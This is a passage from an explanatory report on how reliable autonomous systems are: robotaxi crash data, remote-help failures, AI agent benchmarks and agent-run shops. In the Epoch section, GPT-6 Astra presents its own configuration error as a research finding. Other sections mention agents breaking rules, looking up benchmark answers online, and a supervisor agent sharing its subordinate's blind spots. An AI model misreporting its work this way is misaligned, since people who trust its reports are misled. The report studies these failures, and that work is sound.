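The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals come from a simple calculation on those counts, taking the human rate as exactly known, so they allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human rate.

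The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure, because American drivers don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this second adjustment, which favors Waymo, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would still be 74 percent.

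Serious crashes are so rare that a few cases can noticeably change the results. Three more would lower Waymo's reported reduction from 95 to 90 percent. Waymo confirms these crashes from police reports and classes a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. It also reports a 100 percent reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes there over the same distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having none. Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo groups them with serious injuries. Its total mileage is just short of the 275 million death-free miles that RAND's calculation required.

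Empty cars also bias the comparison with human drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Nobody inside an empty car can be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Waymo would therefore have somewhat fewer injury crashes even if it crashed just as often. Airbag deployments are a useful check because they depend mainly on the force of a collision. Waymo's reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is also 82 percent, which suggests that empty seats explain little of the difference.

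*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It started with federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. These include bumps that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent of the 736 crashes across all companies. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 percent less often.

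The results varied a lot by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, and a 4 percent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is much higher, a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different years, and Teoh and colleagues did not weight the human rate by district. Police may also record minor human crashes less completely in some cities than in others. Waymo probably does have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but it is much less certain that its rate of minor crashes is lower.

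Some critics accept that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver but consider that standard too low. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls it "an unlivable standard". The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 82 percent relative to the average driver, and would still be 64 percent relative to a hypothetical driver with half the average rate. Quartz (2026) reports another limit, that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results are therefore good evidence of safety on those roads but little evidence of safety on others.

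IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That is a fair summary of the safety evidence, which is extensive and fairly consistent. But crash rates are only indirect evidence of autonomy, because they reflect the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. A car that stopped for remote help at every junction could still have a very low crash rate.

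### Tesla's robotaxis

Nobody can make the same comparison for Tesla, because Tesla does not publish the mileage. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee on board as a safety monitor. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

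Commentators estimated the crash rate from Tesla's statement that its fleet had driven roughly 700,000 paid miles through November. DSHR's Blog (2026) extended this to 800,000 miles by mid-January, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared that figure with three benchmarks for human drivers and found Tesla's rate 3.5, 4 or nearly 9 times worse, depending on the benchmark.

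The highest of these is misleading because it uses a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. According to Waymo's notes on method, the American rate is about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the human rate of one crashed vehicle per 303,000 miles. Tesla's rate is then about five times the human rate, not nine. Tesla's 14 crashes also include minor ones. If 22 percent were serious enough for a police report, as in the sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, Tesla would have had about three in 800,000 miles, close to the human rate. That share may be too low for Tesla, since NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025. Three crashes are also far too few to show whether Tesla's rate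 differs from the human one.

A larger problem is that a monitor was on board for all these miles. Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, noted in March that Tesla did not disclose how often the monitors intervened. Without that number, the crash rate only measures how safely the car drives with an attentive employee on board. The car alone would presumably have crashed more often.

Tesla began removing human monitors from some cars in January 2026. By mid-March, Electrek counted about 35 cars in Austin, of which only one was unsupervised, and that one was confined to a small part of the service area. Yet later that month, Tesla told Markey in a letter that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" there since June 2025. By the definition of an autonomy claim, that was wrong for nearly the whole fleet, because those cars still carried a person to correct their driving.

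Tesla also withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information, while Waymo and several other operators did not. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reports that Tesla took five months to add a hospitalization to its report on a July 2025 crash. Tesla later released the descriptions of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. According to Electrek, a monitor was present in every crash.

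Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was controlling the car in two of the 17 crashes. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the operator took over, sped up and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. The second crash happened in January 2026. Markey had asked each company to describe every crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla's letter, dated after both crashes, does not address that question.

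Tesla's newest figures are better, but limited. It reported two crashes of unsupervised cars in Texas between mid-June and mid-July 2026, and in both a human driver hit a stationary Tesla, according to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026). A month without causing a crash is encouraging if the fleet drove a million miles, but trivial if it drove ten thousand. Tesla could show which is the case by publishing its unsupervised mileage every month, along with the number of remote takeovers.

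### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up. Waymo acknowledged that the delays added to the congestion.

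An invented example shows how quickly a rise in questions can overwhelm the agents who answer them. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question per half-hour of driving, and an agent takes 15 seconds to answer. That is about 33 questions a minute, enough to keep eight agents busy, so a staff of 20 seems more than enough. During a blackout, each car sends a question after every two minutes of driving and waits for the answer. Twenty agents can answer only 80 questions a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 12.5 minutes, driving for two of those minutes and standing in the road for the other ten or so.

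The average rate of requests for help doesn't predict demand during a blackout, because cars that normally need help at different times all need it at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

The link itself can also fail. The blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which said hundreds of stuck cars could obstruct emergency crews after an earthquake. Two months later, Waymo told Markey that its cars can find a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact. That may be true of one car on an ordinary evening, but evidently too many cars could not do it during the blackout, when streets were congested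 and other robotaxis were in the way.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw a need to regulate how companies use remote help. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo ended the disruption by ordering the fleet to park and bringing the cars back in waves, and then began giving its software more information about regional power failures. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if necessary. This rule limits the damage whenever many cars need help at once, not only during a power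 failure.

The blackout barely shows up in Waymo's crash statistics because stationary cars rarely injure anyone. If another blackout strands cars, it should show up in California's new count of immobilised vehicles.

### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

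Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo declined to stop. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars, which for software means an update. When the district issued a statement in mid-January, it had counted 24 violations, including one two days earlier, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

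The usual measures would not have revealed this fault. The cars had no test drivers, so there were no takeovers to count, and passing a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. The district knew because its buses carry cameras that film passing traffic.

One of the January violations had a different cause. On the 12th, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

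Markey's office took the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars do not follow dangerous advice. It is good evidence, since the car had stopped correctly before a person's advice led it to drive on. The office also wondered whether the agent lacked an American driving licence. But the NTSB placed the agent in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines.

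Investigators can establish this much about a single event because they can obtain the question the car sent, the agent's answer and the video from the bus, but they cannot derive a rate from one event. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, which makes Waymo's claim to do better than people plausible. Testing that claim would require Waymo to publish how many stopped school buses its cars encounter and the district to count the human drivers who pass stopped buses.

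## How reliably do software agents do real work?

A driverless car does much the same job on every trip, so testers can count its failures per mile. A software agent might edit a video and then cancel an airline booking, and no single unit like the mile suits both tasks. Testers have instead measured how much paid work agents complete to a client's standard, how long a task they can manage, and how much their results vary when they repeat a task. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

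### Paid projects from a freelance market

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index because scores on research benchmarks did not show how much paid work AI could take over. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, built the index with the data company Scale AI. The team started with 550 projects from the freelance platform Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the work that a freelancer delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

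An agent receives a client's brief, input files and a set of tools, and has to deliver finished work without any contact with the client. One brief is for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with a recording of the voiceover as the only input file. Another is for a 3D model of the client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone.

Three trained evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. Each decides whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority verdict counts. The index's "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. According to Scale AI, the evaluators agree 94.4 percent of the time.

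The best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects at launch in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a 41.3 percent pass rate for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
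| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5 percent | 6 | 1 to 5 percent |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.3 percent | 15 | 4 to 10 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3 percent | 20 | 5 to 13 percent |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8 percent | 38 | 12 to 21 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3 percent | 99 | 35 to 48 percent |

Scale AI publishes no confidence intervals, so the ones here are calculated from the counts in the table, which are the whole numbers that match the published rates. The intervals allow for chance in which projects the team collected. Those in the last two rows do not overlap, and the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

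The increase from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects changes in the agents' tools and budgets as well as better models. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a more generous set-up for the July results, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. This is a fair test of what agents can do, because no person takes part and a business could use the same arrangement.

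When trials are missing, counting them as failures gives a minimum score. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that American export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, of which it had passed 35, or 16.1 percent. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that even if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, well ahead of the others. The later figure of 15.8 percent implies that it passed three of the 22.

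### What the index leaves out

The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The team excluded work that involves dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose value takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Freelancers can normally ask what the client meant or show a draft, and some of the skill in the job is in doing this well. The briefs in the index are complete enough to make this unnecessary, so the 41.3 percent applies to work that is already well specified.

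The automation rate also counts every project equally, whatever it is worth. An agent that passes the cheap projects and fails the expensive ones could have a high automation rate but earn very little. Scale AI therefore also reports the dollars an agent would have earned. In the early results, agents succeeded mostly in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Of the failed projects, 45.6 percent were of poor quality, 35.7 percent had missing or unfinished parts, and 17.6 percent had corrupt or unusable files. Some projects failed in more than one way.

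A client who uses an agent with a 41.3 percent success rate still has to check which deliveries are good. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this step with an AI judge that opened both pieces of work in the proper applications. The team adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed more than twice as much of their work as people had, 17.9 percent versus 6.25 percent for GPT-5.5 and 18.8 percent versus 8.33 percent for Opus 4.8.

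The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, as robot simulators often do while getting the success rates wrong. Like the agents it grades, the judge has to operate professional software, and the Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to a shared weakness at this. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and untextured. Someone who looked only at the picture would accept the work. Checking an agent's output can therefore take much of the skill that the client hoped not to pay for.

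### Work that is two-thirds right

Employees at Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. That score measures progress on the tasks. The success rate was zero, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

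In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. The report would look complete, so a manager would find the error hard to spot without checking the settings.

The tasks originally included making a basic chart, but Epoch removed that one because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. The zero success rate therefore slightly understates how much of the work agents can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch tested six models again in November, none met the employee standard.

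The difference between partial and complete success is also large in professional tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 such tasks from 55 industries. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4 percent on average but passes only 45.9 percent of the tasks.

A job involves interruptions and rules as well as individual tasks. In ORGWorld, a simulation of nine-hour workdays, agents have to handle changing duties and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. The top scores would have been remarkable a year earlier, but the best agent still fails about three days in ten, and a buyer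 who picks a model just outside the leading few gets far worse performance.

### How METR measures task length

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, summarises an agent's ability as a length of time. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

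P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply the agent's success falls each time the task doubles in length, and h is the agent's time horizon, the value of t at which the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. The curve has the same shape as the Rasch model that RoboColosseum uses for robots, but with human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

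In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In February 2026, it first estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The intervals are so wide because METR had few tasks long enough for these models to fail. If an agent completes nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but give little indication of how long. This problem gets worse with each stronger model unless METR adds harder tasks.

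A 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to the work an agent can do reliably. METR also reported that Opus 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. These two figures determine the curve relating task length to success rate, so anyone can calculate the horizon at higher success rates.

| Required chance of success | Longest task, in human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
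| 80 percent | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90 percent | about 7 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99 percent | about 7 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

The seven-second figure is only a rough estimate, because it depends on the shape of the curve far from the 50 percent point, where a simple formula may fit badly. The general pattern is more trustworthy. Someone who needs nine successes in ten has to give the agent tasks much shorter than the headline figure, or have a person check the work.

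A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, though journalists sometimes describe it as the ability to work alone for that long. An agent might finish such a task in 20 minutes, or run for many hours and still fail. Long running times are not a sign of ability either. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and scores 72.6 percent, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 minutes and scores 65.7 percent. The robot that made espresso for 13 hours was repeating a short task. A claim that a system can run unattended for a given time needs a test of that length.

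The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index, which records how long each freelancer worked, and found that newer models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. For example, a professional can sometimes transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models can't do it. The same models may need only minutes to produce digital art or code that would take a person hours. The center therefore doesn't calculate a horizon for the index. METR's figures describe software tasks reasonably well, but an architect or a video editor can't use them to predict what an agent will be able to do.

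### Four dimensions of reliability

Automation rates and time horizons don't show whether an agent that completes a task once would complete it again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They used four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated it as more than an average.

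| Dimension | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How much the outcome, the actions and the cost vary when the agent repeats a task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm follows |

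Outcome consistency has a simple formula. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by that maximum puts the variance on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 gives

consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

When an agent's chance p of completing a task is 0.5, its consistency is 0, because the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. At p = 0.8 it is 0.6², or 0.36, and at p = 1 it is 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. The test averages these scores over all the tasks. An agent that always completes the same eight tasks in ten and never the other two is 80 percent accurate and has a consistency of 1. An agent with an 80 percent chance at every task is also 80 percent accurate, but its consistency is 0.36. Pass^k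 measures the same property in a different way.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and used the observed share of successes as p. With so few runs, an erratic agent looks steadier on average than it is. An agent that truly succeeds half the time will sometimes succeed in four or five of its five runs by luck, and its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. This bias matters little when comparing models that were all run five times, but it makes the absolute scores too high.

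Rabanser and colleagues also recorded each agent's actions to see whether it took the same kinds of steps each time, and in the same order. It is debatable whether this belongs in a reliability score. An auditor would like every refund to follow the same procedure, but a programmer may not care whether an agent writes the test before or after the code. They accept that some users will want to leave this measure out.

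To measure robustness, they divided an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy and capped the score at 1. An agent that falls from 60 to 54 percent scores 0.9. They injected faults, including failed logins and broken tool responses, with a probability of 0.2. If each of ten tool calls in a task could fail at that rate, 89 percent of runs would contain at least one fault, so this is a fairly severe test. They also changed the names and formats of data and had an AI model reword each instruction in five ways.

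Predictability was tested by asking each agent, after a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user find the 30 percent of tasks that failed.

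The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its breaches. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a disaster. An agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1 percent of tasks and breaks no rules in the rest would still score 0.99.

### Results for 15 models

The tests used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and has to follow company policy while changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. The 15 models ranged from early 2024 releases (GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) to 2026 releases (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

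Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order, and their costs varied widely, particularly on GAIA.

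Most models coped well with failed tools and altered data formats, presumably because an agent that sees an error message can try again. Surprisingly, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning harmed many models' performance more. An ordinary customer is far more likely to phrase a request unusually than to cause a server error, so this weakness probably matters more in practice. The latest models generally handled rewording somewhat better.

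Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. So a recent agent's confidence may match how often it succeeds overall without showing which tasks it failed. A company needs to know this to send only the doubtful cases to a person. The newest models also broke far fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

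These findings have important limits. Each benchmark used one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold could change a model's results. An AI model judged the safety breaches. The researchers set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero wherever they could. Companies often use a higher setting, so their agents may be less consistent than those in these tests.

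The study also did not include the models that now lead the tests of paid work, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. A small test of a newer model had more favourable results. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks that use Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs and completed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once.

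Those totals are enough to estimate the model's consistency. One task failed all three times, and the other two failures fell on one or two other tasks, so the model completed either 18 or 19 tasks every time. The formula above then gives an outcome consistency between 0.92 and 0.96. Using three runs per task overstates consistency even more than using five would, and programming tasks with clear requirements are among the easiest to perform consistently. Still, the result is good evidence that an agent can now be both accurate and consistent on a well-defined kind of work.

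### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in consistency, so reliability needs its own measure. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this need would disappear if better models reached 100 percent accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. But they argue that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and that designers keep producing harder benchmarks.

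By the consistency formula, an agent with an average success rate of a has an average consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 99 percent accuracy, that minimum is 0.96, so measuring consistency separately would add almost nothing. At 92 percent, Fable 5.1's rate on the Rails tasks, the minimum is 0.71. At 60 percent it is 0.04, so the agent could be anything from almost completely erratic to perfectly steady. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, where the minimum is 0.03 and accuracy is again almost no guide to consistency. The objection therefore holds only for tasks that agents have nearly mastered, which excludes most of the paid work in the index.

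Even a perfect benchmark score guarantees robustness only if the benchmark includes the variation that the agent will meet in use. An agent could complete every task in a benchmark and still fail when a customer words the same request differently. Similarly, robots with near-perfect scores on LIBERO failed when somebody moved the camera.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, go further and argue that a reliability claim is meaningless without a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. As with driverless cars, an update can make earlier evidence out of date. A company that changes the model, the instructions or a tool should therefore retest whatever the change affects, which is demanding for products that may change every few weeks.

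Pan and colleagues also count an agent as behaving reliably when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. This is sensible for safety, but it means an agent can be reliable without being autonomous. An agent that passed every difficult refund to a human would be highly reliable by this definition, even though each referral is an intervention. A seller who reports such an agent's reliability should also report the share of cases it referred.

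### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores assume that the benchmark marks work correctly, which was often false for τ-bench. A 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. If all of these errors caused the marking program to reject correct work, a perfect agent would score 52 percent. Errors can also give an agent credit for doing the wrong thing.

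Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks for their main results, then compared these with results on all 50. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks. Calibration was also better, because an agent that is rightly 95 percent confident in an answer looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Consistency was not reliably better, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times looks perfectly consistent even if the key marks it wrong every time.

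Faulty answer keys distort some measures much more than others, and they can make a model look as if it has stopped improving when it has reached the highest score the key allows. Removing the bad tasks leaves only 26, so each one is worth almost four percentage points and small differences between agents mean little.

Other benchmarks share τ-bench's problem. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in one round, classed one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common errors are, but a buyer should at least ask whether anyone independent has checked a benchmark's answers. The Remote Labor Index has the advantage of using human evaluators, who don't need a fixed answer key, but they cost much more and can disagree.

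### Copies of websites and live ones

Many tests of web agents use copies of websites on the testers' own computers. In WebArena, for example, agents work in replicas of a shop, a forum and other sites. The testers can restore the shop to the same state before each trial, so every agent sees the same pages. They can also let the agent place orders without spending money, then inspect the database to see whether it bought the right item.

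Testers have none of this control over a live website. It may show a pop-up, require a login or block automated visitors, and its owner can redesign it between two trials. Prices and stock also change, so an answer that was correct when the testers wrote the key may be wrong a month later. Testers also have to avoid tasks that would buy something or send a message to a stranger, so many of the most important actions go untested. An agent with access to the live web may also find a benchmark's answers online, which would inflate its score.

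Agents' scores depend at least as much on the choice of tasks as on whether the websites are live. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that the model behind its Operator agent succeeded on 58 percent of the tasks in WebArena, which uses copies of websites, and 87 percent of those in WebVoyager, which uses 15 live websites. Later that year, researchers led by Ohio State University tested Operator on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and it succeeded on 61 percent. The two scores on live websites differed by 26 points, and both were higher than the score on copies.

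These are early results for an agent that newer ones have long surpassed, and the three tests score success differently. To isolate the effect of the live web, testers would need to give one agent the same tasks on a live site and on a recent copy of it, several times each. Rabanser and colleagues recommend something easier: changing the copies regularly, for instance by renaming fields, rearranging pages and introducing faults, and repeating the tests at regular intervals. An agent that passes on one version of a shopping site but fails on the next has probably learned the layout instead of the task.

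## What happens when software agents run real operations?

Running a real shop tests an agent in many ways that a copy of a website does not. Suppliers deliver late, customers lie, staff miss shifts, and a bad decision in April can still cost money in September. Since 2025, the startup Andon Labs has put software agents in charge of several small businesses, at first with Anthropic. The agents have done many individual tasks well, but people have stepped in at several important moments.

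### Five businesses with an agent in charge

| Business | Model | Time and money | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase, Anthropic's office | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month in 2025 | Andon Labs stocked the fridge and played the wholesaler | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Several months in 2025 | People approved purchases, stocked shelves and sorted out disputes | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
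| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom machine | The set-ups from both phases | Late 2025 | The reporters were customers trying to break it | Gave away its stock and went bankrupt |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Fable 5.2 | Since April 2026; $100,000 | Staff run the shop floor; Andon Labs steps in on some decisions | About $60,000 left in September |
| Café in Stockholm | Google Gemini | Since April 2026; $21,000 | Baristas make and serve everything | Still unprofitable in November |

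Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first of these shops, a small fridge with baskets on top. The agent had to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Its email tool could not send real messages, so Andon Labs' staff answered as the wholesaler without the agent knowing. The agent quickly found suppliers for unusual requests. But it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

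Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The cause of the improvement is uncertain because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and the customers, who were Anthropic employees, gradually tired of pressing the agent for discounts.

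Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a supervising agent, which it named Seymour Cash and made chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. However, the supervisor approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. It also made an arithmetic error in one message, putting the gap to a $15,000 revenue target at $12,287.25 when the sales figure it gave implies $12,350.80. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the supervisor tended to miss the same problems as the agent it was checking. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the supervisor.

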